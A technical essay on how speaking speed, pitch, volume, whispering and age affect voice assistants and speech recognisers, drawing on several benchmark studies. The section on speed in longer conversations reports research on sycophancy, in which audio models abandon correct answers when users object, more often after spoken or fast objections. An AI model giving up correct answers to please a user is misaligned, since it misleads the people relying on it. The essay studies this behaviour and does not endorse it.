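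Slow speech can run past the 30 seconds of audio that Whisper's encoder takes in. A 20-second question lasts 40 seconds at half speed. Whisper's transcription software works through long recordings one section at a time, so a cascaded system can still receive the whole question. An end-to-end model that runs the encoder only once would lose the last 10 seconds, which in a multiple-choice question probably contain some of the options.

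VoiceBench's multi-subject multiple-choice questions last 23.6 seconds on average, so a typical one would exceed the 30-second limit at 0.75x speed. Chen and colleagues ran the speed test on much shorter requests, which average 5.7 seconds. Requests longer than 7.5 seconds still exceed the limit at quarter speed, so missing audio could explain some of the loss at very slow speeds.

### Tests on models

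Speed affected the voice assistants in VoiceBench more than age, pitch or volume did. The 2024 preprint reported that end-to-end models got significantly worse below 0.5x and above 1.5x, while the cascade of Whisper and Llama performed consistently from 0.25x to 2x. The published version describes notable drops only at high speed. The thresholds are approximate because Chen and colleagues plotted the scores without listing them.

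The synthetic voice read about 173 words a minute at normal speed, so the upper threshold is around 260 words a minute. That is close to the point where human comprehension starts to fall quickly, and few people talk that fast for long. The lower threshold is around 86 words a minute, which is very slow for most adults but not for some people with speech or language disorders.

The encoder can't be the only reason the end-to-end models do worse on fast speech, because the cascade uses the same encoder as DiVA and LLaMA-Omni and handled a wider range of speeds. At 2x, the encoder's vectors must still have contained enough information for Whisper's own decoder to write a usable transcript, but the end-to-end models apparently failed to use it.

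The recogniser's size also matters. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of Whisper on short synthetic sentences at half, normal and double speed. Only the smaller versions did worse on the fast sentences than on the others. An app that runs a small recogniser on a phone could therefore have trouble with fast speech that a larger system would transcribe correctly.

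On exam questions, the average losses were small. When Cui and colleagues gave each question a random speed between 0.5x and 2x, GLM-4-Voice's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 34.7%, and that of a Whisper and Llama cascade fell from 55.3% to 54.2%. With almost 14,000 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so GLM-4-Voice's loss is much too large to be chance, but the cascade's might be. The other four models scored below the 25% expected from guessing even at normal speed, so their results are of little use for measuring the effect of speed.

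These averages could hide a larger loss of accuracy at high speeds. If Cui and colleagues' speeds were spread evenly over the range and GLM-4-Voice lost accuracy only above 1.5x, it would have lost about 9 points on the one-third of questions above that speed. Cui and colleagues didn't report results by speed, so we can't check this.

*PolySpeech-100* used milder speed changes of 0.8x and 1.2x. It tested four open end-to-end models on multiple-choice questions about spoken passages. The table shows their accuracy (%) for ten major languages and for 19 regional varieties of Chinese.

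| Model | Major languages, normal | 0.8x | 1.2x | Chinese dialects, normal | 0.8x | 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 68.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 61.1 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 78.6 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 60.4 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 66.1 |

Most of the losses are under 4 points. Heavy background noise lowered the same models' scores by 9 to 19 points in the major languages, so a modest change of speed is a much smaller problem. The exception is Fun-Audio-Chat, which lost 8.8 points on fast dialect speech. *PolySpeech-100* suggests that compressing the speech makes an unfamiliar accent harder for some models to recognize. That is plausible, since Fun-Audio-Chat lost only 2.6 points on fast speech in the major languages. But the change of pitch or the synthetic dialect recordings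 could also have contributed.

The same pattern appears in 81 less widely supported languages, where Fun-Audio-Chat scored 43.3% at normal speed and 38.1% at 1.2x. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 4% in the major languages. Faster speech may therefore cause the most trouble for speakers whom a model already understands poorly.

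### Speed in a longer conversation

A speaker's speed can affect how accurately a model speaks, as well as how well it understands a question. Pouw and colleagues gave SpiritLM, a model that works with both text and speech, between one and five examples of a written sentence followed by a recording of it, then a new written sentence to speak. SpiritLM was much worse at producing the right words when the examples were at double speed. Examples at half speed did not make it worse, and a single slow example helped slightly in some cases.

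SpiritLM represents speech as codes that each cover 25 milliseconds, so doubling the speed halves the number of codes in an example. Pouw and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer repeated codes for the model to match when it searches earlier codes for a pattern to copy. They showed that the parts of the model that do this matching are essential for learning from the examples, but they didn't test whether fewer repeated codes explain the effect of speed.

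The model also copied the speed of its examples, speaking more slowly after one slow example and clearly faster after three fast ones. But the task was reading a sentence aloud, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant answers a fast talker's questions less accurately.

Speed can also affect whether a model gives in when a user disagrees with it. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. After a model answered a question, the user objected, for example by asking whether it was sure or by suggesting a different answer. To test speed, the researchers gave Qwen2-Audio and a small audio version of GPT-4o synthetic spoken objections at 0.5x, 1x and 1.5x.

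The models abandoned correct answers 4.8 percentage points less often when the speech was slow and 1.7 points more often when it was fast. They were also slightly more likely to accept valid corrections when the speech was slow. Across the 48 combinations of model, question set and type of objection, slow speech made the models less likely to abandon correct answers in 83% of cases, and fast speech made them more likely to do so in 81%.

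These effects are small compared with the effect of speaking instead of typing. Across the five models in the main study, the models abandoned 14.7% of their correct answers after typed negative feedback and 37.4% after spoken negative feedback. Some results also rest on very few cases. On maths problems, the GPT-4o version made so few initial mistakes that a single accepted correction could change its rate of accepting corrections by a third. Assistants may be slightly less compliant with slow talkers, but this needs testing with real voices.

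### Pauses, interruptions and invented text

All of these tests gave the models complete recordings. A live assistant may mistake a slow speaker's pause for the end of their turn, so it can fail speakers whose recorded speech it would understand.

The simplest detectors treat a fixed length of silence as the end of the speaker's turn. In 2025, the default in OpenAI's Realtime API, a tool for building voice apps, was 500 milliseconds. At that setting, if someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with..." and pauses for 300 milliseconds to remember the name of their other medicine, the assistant keeps listening. If a slower speaker pauses for 600 milliseconds at the same point, the assistant starts answering an incomplete question, and the speaker has to talk over the reply or start again.

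A longer limit prevents this but makes everyone wait longer for every answer. Human listeners largely avoid the problem because they use grammar and intonation to predict when a sentence will end. Some newer detectors do something similar. One offered in OpenAI's API estimates from the speaker's words whether they have finished, and waits longer if they probably haven't. This should help anyone who pauses a lot, including many older people, whose speech tends to be slower. But it could work less well for people whose wording is unusual, because the detector has to recognize a finished sentence from its words.

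Many speakers fill their pauses with "uh" or "um", which may stop the assistant from cutting in but adds irrelevant sounds to the question. Chen and colleagues tested this with requests such as "What's, uh, the placebo phenomenon?" On their 5-point scale, the Whisper and Llama cascade barely changed, from 4.68 to 4.65, while Qwen2-Audio fell from 3.89 to 3.36 and VITA from 3.78 to 2.83. The cascade has an advantage because Whisper usually leaves such sounds out of its transcripts. End-to-end models don't have to be worse, though, as LLaMA-Omni lost only 0.06 points.

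Silent pauses can make a recogniser transcribe sentences that nobody said. When a stretch of audio contains little or no speech, Whisper's decoder relies almost entirely on the text it has already produced, and it can continue that text with merely plausible words.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on about 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or gave false information about the speaker. In one case, a remark about a boy taking an umbrella became a claim that he had killed people. Whisper invented text more often for speakers whose recordings contained a larger share of silence.

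Those transcripts date from 2023. When the researchers repeated the test that December, most of the recordings that had produced invented text no longer did. Whisper's public code now has an option to skip long silences when the text near them looks invented. Many applications also use a speech detector to cut silent stretches before transcription. This removes much of the cause of invented text, although a detector that is too strict will also delete quiet speech.

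The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current system, and an average over all speakers does not measure the risk for someone who pauses often. To measure that risk, a developer needs to test the whole system, including the detector that decides when a turn is over, on recordings that contain long pauses.

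## Pitch

Simply playing a recording faster also raises its pitch, so researchers have to test pitch separately to know which change matters. In English, pitch mostly affects what a sentence means rather than which words it contains. A rise at the end can turn "You paid him" into a question, and a jump in pitch on the first syllable helps listeners hear "record" as a noun. But saying a whole sentence five semitones higher doesn't change any of its words.

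Tone languages use pitch to distinguish words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch, "hemp" with a rising one, "horse" with a low, dipping one and "scold" with a falling one. Listeners judge tones against the speaker's usual pitch, so raising a whole recording by the same number of semitones should not change the words. But a model that doesn't capture how pitch moves within a syllable can mistake one word for another. The main pitch tests on voice assistants, by Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, used English, so they don't measure how well models handle tone.

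### Why high voices show vowels less clearly

A high voice can make a vowel harder to identify even in English, because formants show up only where the voice has a harmonic. Suppose a vowel has its first formant at 500 Hz and the resonance is 80 Hz wide, a typical value. A harmonic d Hz away from the centre of a formant with width B is weaker than one exactly at the centre by roughly

loss = 10 × log₁₀(1 + (2d / B)²) decibels.

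The table applies this to voices at roughly the average pitch of a man, a woman and a young child.

| Fundamental frequency | Harmonics on either side of 500 Hz | Loss at the closer one | Harmonics up to 3,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Hz | 480 and 600 Hz | 1 dB | 25 |
| 210 Hz | 420 and 630 Hz | 7 dB | 14 |
| 300 Hz | 300 and 600 Hz | 9 dB | 10 |

For a second vowel, with its first formant at 580 Hz, the closest harmonic in the 120 Hz voice is at 600 Hz instead of 480 Hz, a change that is easy to see in a spectrogram. In the 300 Hz voice, the closest harmonic is at 600 Hz for both vowels, and only the strength of the harmonics differs. Whisper's frequency bands are about 80 Hz apart around 2,000 Hz, so the 120 Hz voice has a harmonic in every band there, while the 300 Hz voice leaves some bands without one.

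A 250 Hz voice has a harmonic at exactly 500 Hz, so it shows a formant there better than a 210 Hz voice does. Pitch also moves constantly in natural speech, so the harmonics sweep across the formants and reveal more of their shape over time. People rarely have trouble identifying vowels at ordinary speaking pitches, but they often can't tell which vowel a soprano is singing when her note is above the vowel's first formant.

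### Two tests that disagree

In VoiceBench, pitch made little difference to most models over a wide range. The exception was VITA, which received lower ratings on high-pitched speech and is one of the few models without a Whisper encoder.

In VoxEval, Cui and colleagues shifted the pitch of each question randomly by up to five semitones up or down, and the models' accuracy was much lower. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the unedited voice, the shifted version and a version with background noise.

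| Model | Unedited | Pitch shifted | Background noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama cascade | 55.3 | 45.7 | 55.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 37.6 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| SpiritLM | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| Moshi | 12.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

Pitch shifts lowered all four models' scores more than any other condition did. SpiritLM and Moshi scored below chance even on unedited speech, so their losses are hard to interpret. The cascade's loss of almost 10 points is the most striking, because noise did not lower its score, although the speech was sometimes only 3 dB stronger than the music behind it.

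Both tests used the same cascade, Whisper large-v3 with Llama 3.1 8B, so the disagreement must come from the tests. A transcription error does more harm in an exam question than in VoiceBench's easy requests, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the cascade lost only about 1 point when Cui and colleagues changed the speed of the same exam questions.

### What the editing tools do to a vowel

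The tests also used different software to change pitch. When people raise their pitch, they mainly stretch their vocal folds, and their formants stay roughly the same. Pitch-shifting software often moves the formants as well.

When Cui and colleagues shifted the pitch of their recordings, they probably moved the formants too. They used audiomentations' *PitchShift*, which offers two methods, and they don't name the one they chose. The older method stretches the recording in time and then resamples it, which is like speeding it back up to its original length. According to the documentation for a similar program, soundgen's *Shift pitch*, this procedure moves both pitch and formants unless an extra step keeps the formants in place. The newer method uses Signalsmith Stretch, whose code can hold the formants still but doesn't do so by default, and *PitchShift* lists no setting to switch this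 on.

Five semitones is a factor of 2^(5/12), or about 1.335. A formant at 500 Hz therefore rises to 667 Hz or falls to 375 Hz. In an average man's voice, the first formant of "head" is near 530 Hz. The downward shift puts it near 397 Hz, almost exactly its normal frequency in "hid".

Because every formant moves by the same factor, the shifted voice sounds like someone with a vocal tract of a different length. Shifting up makes a 17.5 cm tract sound like one of 13.1 cm, close to a child's, and shifting down makes it sound like one of 23.4 cm, longer than almost any person's. The tool also shifts consonants that have no pitch. When it shifts down, the hiss of an "s" centred on 6,000 Hz drops to 4,500 Hz, which makes it sound more like "sh".

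This explanation is plausible but probably accounts for only part of the loss. Faster and slower playback in *PolySpeech-100* also shifted the formants, by up to 3.9 semitones, yet most losses were under 4 points.

If shifts of up to 4 semitones do so little harm, the damage in VoxEval must come from the questions with larger shifts, which would be a fifth of all questions if the random shifts were evenly spread. The cascade would then have to lose about 48 points on that fifth to lose almost 10 points overall, leaving its accuracy there at around 7%. That seems too low for voices that people could still understand. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that something else in the editing also did harm.

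The editing method itself is one possible cause. According to the audiomentations documentation, the older method can smear sudden sounds and make the audio less clear. The bursts in "t" and "k" are sudden sounds, and a recogniser needs them to tell many words apart. Researchers can measure this damage by running a recording through the tool with the shift set to zero. Cui and colleagues describe no such control, so we can't separate the effect of changed pitch from that of worse audio.

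Some newer studies of other tasks include a control for the effects of the pitch-shifting software. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) multiplied the fundamental frequency of recordings by factors from 0.5 to 2. It included a factor of 1, which sends the speech through the same software without changing its pitch.

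*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), which tested whether models can hear pain in a voice, used a gentler method. The method cuts the sound into pieces around each cycle of the vocal folds and spaces them closer together or further apart, which largely preserves the formants. The study shifted pitch by only one semitone up or down and compared the results with audio run through the same tool at zero strength. Even this small shift changed the voice's cycle-to-cycle irregularity by about 0.8 standard deviations of a speaker's normal variation. A shift of five semitones could easily have larger side effects.

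VoiceBench's result also has a gap, because we don't know whether its pitch changes moved the formants. Google Cloud's *AudioConfig*, which documents the text-to-speech setting that Chen and colleagues used, gives a range of 20 semitones in each direction but doesn't mention formants. If the formants stayed in place, most models can handle widely spaced harmonics, and if they moved, the models handled both changes. Either way, ordinary differences in pitch seem to be a small problem for systems with a Whisper encoder. VoxEval's result is better evidence about edited audio than about people with high or low voices.

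### Higher-pitched recordings in EchoMind

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models notice how someone is speaking and respond with empathy, found the opposite effect. It compared the 300 highest-pitched of 1,137 recordings with the rest. The table shows the averages for 14 versions of 12 models. The first two tasks are multiple-choice, and AI judges gave the ratings.

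| Task | 300 highest-pitched | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing features of the voice (% correct) | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Reasoning from voice and words (% correct) | 50.9 | 47.4 |
| How well the reply fits the voice (1–5) | 3.11 | 2.82 |
| Empathy in the sound of the reply (1–5) | 2.70 | 2.65 |

The evidence that the models recognize voice features better in the high-pitched group is weak, since seven of the 14 versions did better and seven did worse. The advantage in reasoning is more consistent, with 12 of the 14 versions scoring higher for that group.

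Pitch probably isn't the cause, because the two groups also differ in emotion, age, the sentences spoken and the questions asked about them. Zhou and colleagues made the recordings expressive, with speakers who shout, whisper, sob, or sound surprised or exhausted, and some who have a child's or an older person's voice. Shouting, surprised and children's voices are all higher in pitch, and they may also be easier to notice than tired or hoarse ones.

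The results for male and female voices in the same test support this reading. Female voices are usually higher, so the models should do better with them if high pitch itself helps. But on recognizing features of the voice, the models scored 45.2% with female voices and 45.1% with male ones. On reasoning, they scored 2.2 points higher with female voices, a smaller gap than the 3.6 points between the pitch groups.

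Models are also bad at judging pitch when asked directly. *VocalGrad* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an edit had raised or lowered a property of a recording. For pitch and speaking speed, they performed near chance, and rewording the question didn't reliably help. Three open models still performed close to chance after seeing four solved examples. Pitch can still affect a model's answers, for example by causing transcription errors, even if the model can't identify the pitch. But it seems unlikely that the models in EchoMind did better because they recognized a high pitch.

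### Women's and men's voices

Shifting pitch poorly imitates the difference between women's and men's voices. Women's average pitch is nearly 10 semitones higher than men's, but their formants are only about 15 to 20% higher, or roughly 3 semitones. Software that shifts both by the same amount produces a combination rare in real people, while raising only the pitch of a man's voice leaves the formants too low for a typical woman.

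VoiceBench's synthetic voices allow a more direct comparison. Two text-to-speech programs each read the 199 requests in one male and one female voice, and six models answered. Answers to the female voice got the higher rating in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the average advantage was only 0.12 points on the 5-point scale with one program and 0.04 with the other. Each program used one voice per sex, so the particular voices could easily have caused the difference.

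There is more evidence from real speakers on speech recognition, and much of the recent evidence shows more errors for men than for women. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found higher word error rates for men in every analysis and with every recogniser it tested, although the difference was statistically significant in only some of these comparisons. In 2017, however, the linguist Rachael Tatman found that YouTube's automatic captions were less accurate for women, as the widely spaced harmonics of higher-pitched voices might lead us to expect.

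The gap between men's and women's error rates varies a lot between datasets. In Fair-speech, a set of voice commands from Meta, men's error rate was about twice women's. According to *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), this gap is far larger than comparable studies have found. It probably depends partly on who took part and how they made their recordings. To reduce such problems, the study excluded recordings with speech less than 10 dB above the noise.

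Noise can also affect the gap. *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025) measured recognition at three noise levels. Women's speech had fewer errors than men's when the noise was 5 dB stronger than the speech and when the two were equally strong, though the second result was only just significant (p = 0.048). There was no significant difference when the speech was 5 dB stronger than the noise. Testing only in quiet conditions could therefore miss a gap that appears in noise.

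Differences in how people talk may matter more than pitch. In 2005, Martine Adda-Decker and Lori Lamel compared recognition errors on French and American English speech from broadcasts and telephone conversations. Women had lower error rates in every condition. They also kept closer to standard pronunciations, used fewer filled pauses and repeated themselves less often than men. A test in which everyone says the same words can't detect a gap with these causes. An average gap also doesn't predict how well a recogniser will understand a particular woman or man, because both groups include careful and careless speakers.

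## Volume

A voice can reach a speech-language model quietly because the speaker is whispering, the phone is across the room, or someone turned the recording down. These cases affect a model very differently, so it helps to have separate words for them, though people usually call them all volume.

A recording's level is the size of the numbers in its waveform, whereas loudness depends on the listener. Vocal effort is how hard the speaker uses their voice, from whispering to shouting. The speech-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of all other sound in the recording. In decibels it is 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power), so it is 0 dB when the two powers are equal.

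Turning up a loudspeaker changes only the loudness. Holding the phone closer raises the level and the speech-to-noise ratio, even though the speaker makes no more vocal effort.

### Turning down a clean recording

Halving every number in a waveform cuts its power to a quarter, a drop of about 6 dB. Since log₁₀(1/4) is about −0.6, nearly every cell S of Whisper's log-mel spectrogram falls by 0.6. Whisper's code then rescales each cell:

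input = (S + 4) / 4,

so the encoder's input falls by about 0.15. According to Radford and colleagues, the rescaling keeps the input between −1 and 1, with an average near zero over the training data. The values within one recording can span at most 2, since the 80 dB floor limits S to a range of 8. Halving the amplitude therefore moves the whole picture by 7.5% of its maximum range.

Whisper's code doesn't normalize the volume of recordings, so the encoder receives this offset. The encoder can probably ignore small offsets, because the internet audio it learned from must have varied widely in volume. Cutting the amplitude to a hundredth is a harsher test, because it shifts the input by 1, which is half its maximum range, and few training recordings would have been so quiet.

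VoiceBench (Chen et al.) changed the volume of a synthetic voice and found notable losses only at extremely low volume, which fits this calculation. But the voice was clean and its vocal effort didn't change, so the experiment tested little beyond recording level.

### What a very low level destroys

A computer stores each measurement of a waveform as a whole number of steps. In the usual 16-bit format, these numbers run from −32,768 to 32,767. Whisper's file loader converts all audio to this format, even if the original was more precise.

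Suppose the strongest vowels in a recording reach a tenth of the full range, or about 3,300 steps. The "th" in "thin" is nearly 30 dB weaker, so it reaches about 100 steps. If someone turns the recording down by 60 dB and saves it, both shrink by a factor of 1,000. The vowels now reach only about 3 steps, which distorts their waveforms, while the "th" reaches 0.1 and rounds to zero. Turning the recording back up makes the distorted vowels louder but can't restore the "th".

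Rounding is a likely cause of the lower scores in VoiceBench at extremely low volume, since a clean synthetic voice has no room noise to mask the rounding errors. Chen and colleagues also tested coarser rounding, by storing the audio with fewer bits, along with echo, white noise and clipping. These four recording problems generally hurt the models' performance more than changes to the speaker did.

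In real recordings, the microphone's own noise is usually the first limit. In a typical phone, this faint hiss is equivalent to a sound of around 30 dB. A whisper that arrives at 40 dB is only 10 dB above it. Many phones boost quiet input automatically, but this raises the hiss by the same amount.

### Speaking softly in a noisy room

Room noise affects a recording in the same way as the microphone's hiss, but is often much stronger. Suppose speech reaches a microphone at 60 dB and the room's noise at 45 dB, a speech-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. Turning the recording down by 15 dB lowers both equally, so the ratio stays the same. If the person speaks 15 dB more softly instead, the speech arrives at 45 dB and the ratio falls to 0 dB.

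In a log spectrogram, the value of a cell with speech power P and noise power N exceeds that of a cell with the same noise alone by log₁₀((P + N) / N). The table shows this difference for a strong vowel whose power is 20 dB above the noise in its cell, and for a weak consonant 5 dB above it.

| Sound | Normal speech | Recording turned down 15 dB | Speaker 15 dB softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vowel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
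| Weak consonant | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The soft speaker's vowel stands out about as much as the consonant did before, and the consonant has almost disappeared.

Distance has a similar effect. In open space, speech weakens by 6 dB each time the distance from the mouth doubles, while the background noise stays about the same. Moving a phone from 25 centimetres to a metre away therefore weakens the speech by about 12 dB, although the drop is smaller indoors because of echoes.

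### How much noise harms models

People with normal hearing can typically understand about half the words in simple sentences even when steady noise is a few decibels stronger than the speech.

*PolySpeech-100* tested models by adding white noise, a steady hiss, to its spoken passages. Light noise, meant to imitate a quiet office, was about 20 dB weaker than the speech. Heavy noise, meant to imitate a busy street, was 0 to 5 dB weaker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

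| Model | Major languages, clean | Light noise | Heavy noise | 81 less supported languages, clean | Light noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84.8 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 61.1 | 58.5 | 49.3 | 33.7 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 47.4 | 31.6 | 29.5 | 28.7 |

In the major languages, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen2.5-Omni were equally accurate on clean speech, but heavy noise lowered Fun-Audio-Chat's accuracy by 19.1 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's by 9.0. *PolySpeech-100* suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni's training included more noisy speech.

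Noise, like fast speech, does the most damage in languages a model already understands poorly. Fun-Audio-Chat lost about a third of its advantage over guessing in the major languages and two-thirds in the less supported ones. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 15% and 47%. The drops in raw score are smaller in the less supported languages, mostly because those scores can't fall far below the 25% expected from guessing.

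The kind of noise matters as well as its strength. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on sentences played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a distant microphone. Word error rates were 4% to 11% in a quiet room, 10% to 50% with a television playing, and 39% to 95% with several people talking in the background. Background talk is especially harmful because it occupies the same frequencies as the speaker's voice. Most systems mainly left words out and rarely transcribed what the other people said.

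### How effort changes a voice

In all these tests, researchers added noise to speech recorded in quiet. In a real noisy room, people raise their voices without deciding to. This is called the Lombard effect, after the French physician Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911.

Raising the voice changes more than the level of speech. The vocal folds close more abruptly, which puts a larger share of the energy into high frequencies. Vowels last longer, and the pitch and first formant rise. Listeners understand raised speech better than ordinary speech at the same speech-to-noise ratio, because the stronger high frequencies carry much of the information about consonants.

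Murmuring weakens the high frequencies in speech. Turning up the recording restores the overall level, but the high frequencies are still weak compared with the rest, and noise covers them first.

Shouting can also shift a vowel's first formant far enough to make it resemble another vowel. A shout close to the microphone can exceed the largest value that the recording can store. The software then cuts off the peaks, which is called clipping. VoiceBench tested clipping on an ordinary synthetic voice, so it didn't test the changes that shouting makes to the voice itself.

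### Whispered speech

When people whisper, they hold their vocal folds apart, so the folds don't vibrate. Air rushing through the gap makes a hiss, and the throat and mouth shape it into speech. The formants remain, but the fundamental frequency and its harmonics disappear, so amplifying a whisper doesn't turn it into normal speech. A whispered "zip" sounds much like "sip", because the main difference between them is whether the vocal folds vibrate during the first consonant.

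Whispering should hurt recognition most in tone languages, since it removes the pitch that distinguishes many of their words. *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025) provides 30 hours of whispered Mandarin and 30 hours of the same material in a normal voice. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare recognisers by character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words. The error rate rose from 4.0% on normal speech to 18.9% on whispered speech for OpenAI's Whisper, and from 0.7% to 19.5% for Alibaba's Fun-ASR. It rose only from 0.65% to 1.6% for ByteDance's Seed-ASR, so context and the remaining sound must usually be enough to identify the words.

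Whispering can also widen the gap between accents. In the English tests by Xu and colleagues, Whisper's word error rate rose from 5.3% to 8.2% for American speakers and from 8.7% to 19.0% for Singaporean speakers.

Mansoor and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on commercial systems, using studio recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. For each system, the table shows word error rates (%), the number of speakers with an error rate of 20% or more when whispering, and errors in the test with background talk.

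| System | Normal | Whispered | Speakers at 20% or more | Background talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 81.7 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1 | 94.9 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2 | 8.1 | 17 | 59.6 |
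| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 1.2 | 8.3 | 16 | 52.5 |
| Whisper large-v3, self-hosted | 1.5 | 11.5 | 20 | 62.5 |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9 | 25.0 | 45 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 1.1 | 32.0 | 56 | 50.9 |

A test on normal speech can't predict how well a system will handle whispering. Zoom's system is among the best on normal speech but misses about a quarter of whispered words. That figure is an average, and results varied widely between people, with error rates of 20% or more for 45 of the 107 speakers.

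The five systems that did worst on whispers are the five that did best with background talk. One guess is that they use harmonics to pick out the main speaker, which would help with background talk but fail on whispers, which have no harmonics. Gemini's place in the pattern is also uncertain, because it returned no text within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 clips with background talk.

The whispered recordings were made in a soundproof studio and use a well-known passage that the systems may have seen in training. Whispers recorded by a phone on a train should be harder for them. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) found that noise at the same level relative to the speech generally hurt performance more on whispered speech than on normal speech, although the task was to confirm who was speaking.

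These studies scored transcripts rather than answers, but a missing word can easily lead to a wrong answer. In a smaller test with one speaker, both AssemblyAI models dropped at least the last three words of 4 out of 16 whispered messages. The shortened transcript can look like a complete sentence, so an assistant has no obvious sign that words are missing.

Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for real whispers. In listening tests for *WhispSynth* (2026), CosyVoice3, a strong text-to-speech system, produced clear, natural speech, but listeners could tell it wasn't really whispered.

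### The detector in front of the model

Some of these losses happen before the audio reaches the recogniser, because a speech detector trained on normal voices can mistake a whisper for background noise and remove it.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this by running the same copy of Whisper with and without Silero, a common detector. When they sent all the audio, the word error rate on the 107 whispering speakers was 11.5%. When Silero removed what it classed as silence, the rate rose to 38.3%. Another detector, TEN, raised it only to 14.4%. Error rates on normal speech barely changed, so a developer who tested only normal voices would miss the problem. Making Silero more sensitive didn't solve it.

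Most of the words missing from Qwen3-ASR's transcripts of whispered speech were lost because of the speech detection in the researchers' own setup. Loosening the detection settings reduced the share of missing words in the 16 whispered messages from 32% to 6%.

But sending all the audio includes the silences that lead recognisers to invent text. Without a detector to remove silence, the self-hosted Whisper wrote a stray word or full stop for 6 of 10 clips that contained no speech. Xu and colleagues tested for the same problem on a harder set of clips, which contained machine hum, wind and speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about 25% of these clips. A model the researchers trained to estimate how reliable the sound was wrote text for only 4.5%, and it also made slightly fewer errors than Seed-ASR on whispered Mandarin.

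### People who speak softly

Some people speak softly by choice, for example to ask a medical question on a bus or to avoid waking a child. Others have trouble speaking louder. A paralyzed vocal fold can make a voice weak and breathy, lung disease can reduce the air available for speech, and voices often weaken in old age.

In 1997, the speech researchers Cynthia Fox and Lorraine Ramig found that people with Parkinson's disease spoke about 2 to 4 dB more softly than healthy people of similar age. This difference should hardly affect a model in a quiet room, but it can matter a lot in noise. Near the point where human listeners catch half the words, they miss roughly another 10% of the words for each decibel the speech drops.

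Many people with Parkinson's don't notice how quiet they are. In 1999, Aileen Ho and colleagues found that patients with soft speech didn't raise their voices normally when background noise increased, although they could speak louder when asked. Tests that add noise to speech recorded in quiet probably overstate the difficulty noise causes for most people, who would raise their voices, but are closer to what happens to someone whose voice stays the same.

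## Age

Old age can make speech quieter, slower, rougher and more broken up by pauses. Children differ from other speakers in even more ways, from the size of their vocal tract to the words they choose. A test that compares age groups therefore measures the combined effect of several properties, and these can differ considerably between two people of the same age.

### Children's voices

According to *Adults’ Perception of Children’s Vowel Production*, the distance from the vocal folds to the lips is about 6 to 8 cm at birth and 15 to 18 cm in adulthood. A shorter tract raises the formants and also spreads them out. *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* uses the tube model of the vocal tract to express this as

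ΔF = c / 2L,

where ΔF is the gap between neighbouring formants, c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tract. For a 17.5 cm tract the gap is 1,000 Hz, and for a child's 12 cm tract it is about 1,460 Hz. The third formant of a neutral vowel is therefore at 2,500 Hz for the adult and about 3,650 Hz for the child. Traditional phone lines cut out sound above about 3,400 Hz, so a child's call can lose a formant that an adult's call keeps. Whisper's spectrogram reaches 8,000 Hz and would include it if the microphone and connection let it through.

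Boys and girls have similar pitch until about age 12. This may be why *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) found no notable difference in recognition errors between them, whereas such errors often differ between men and women.

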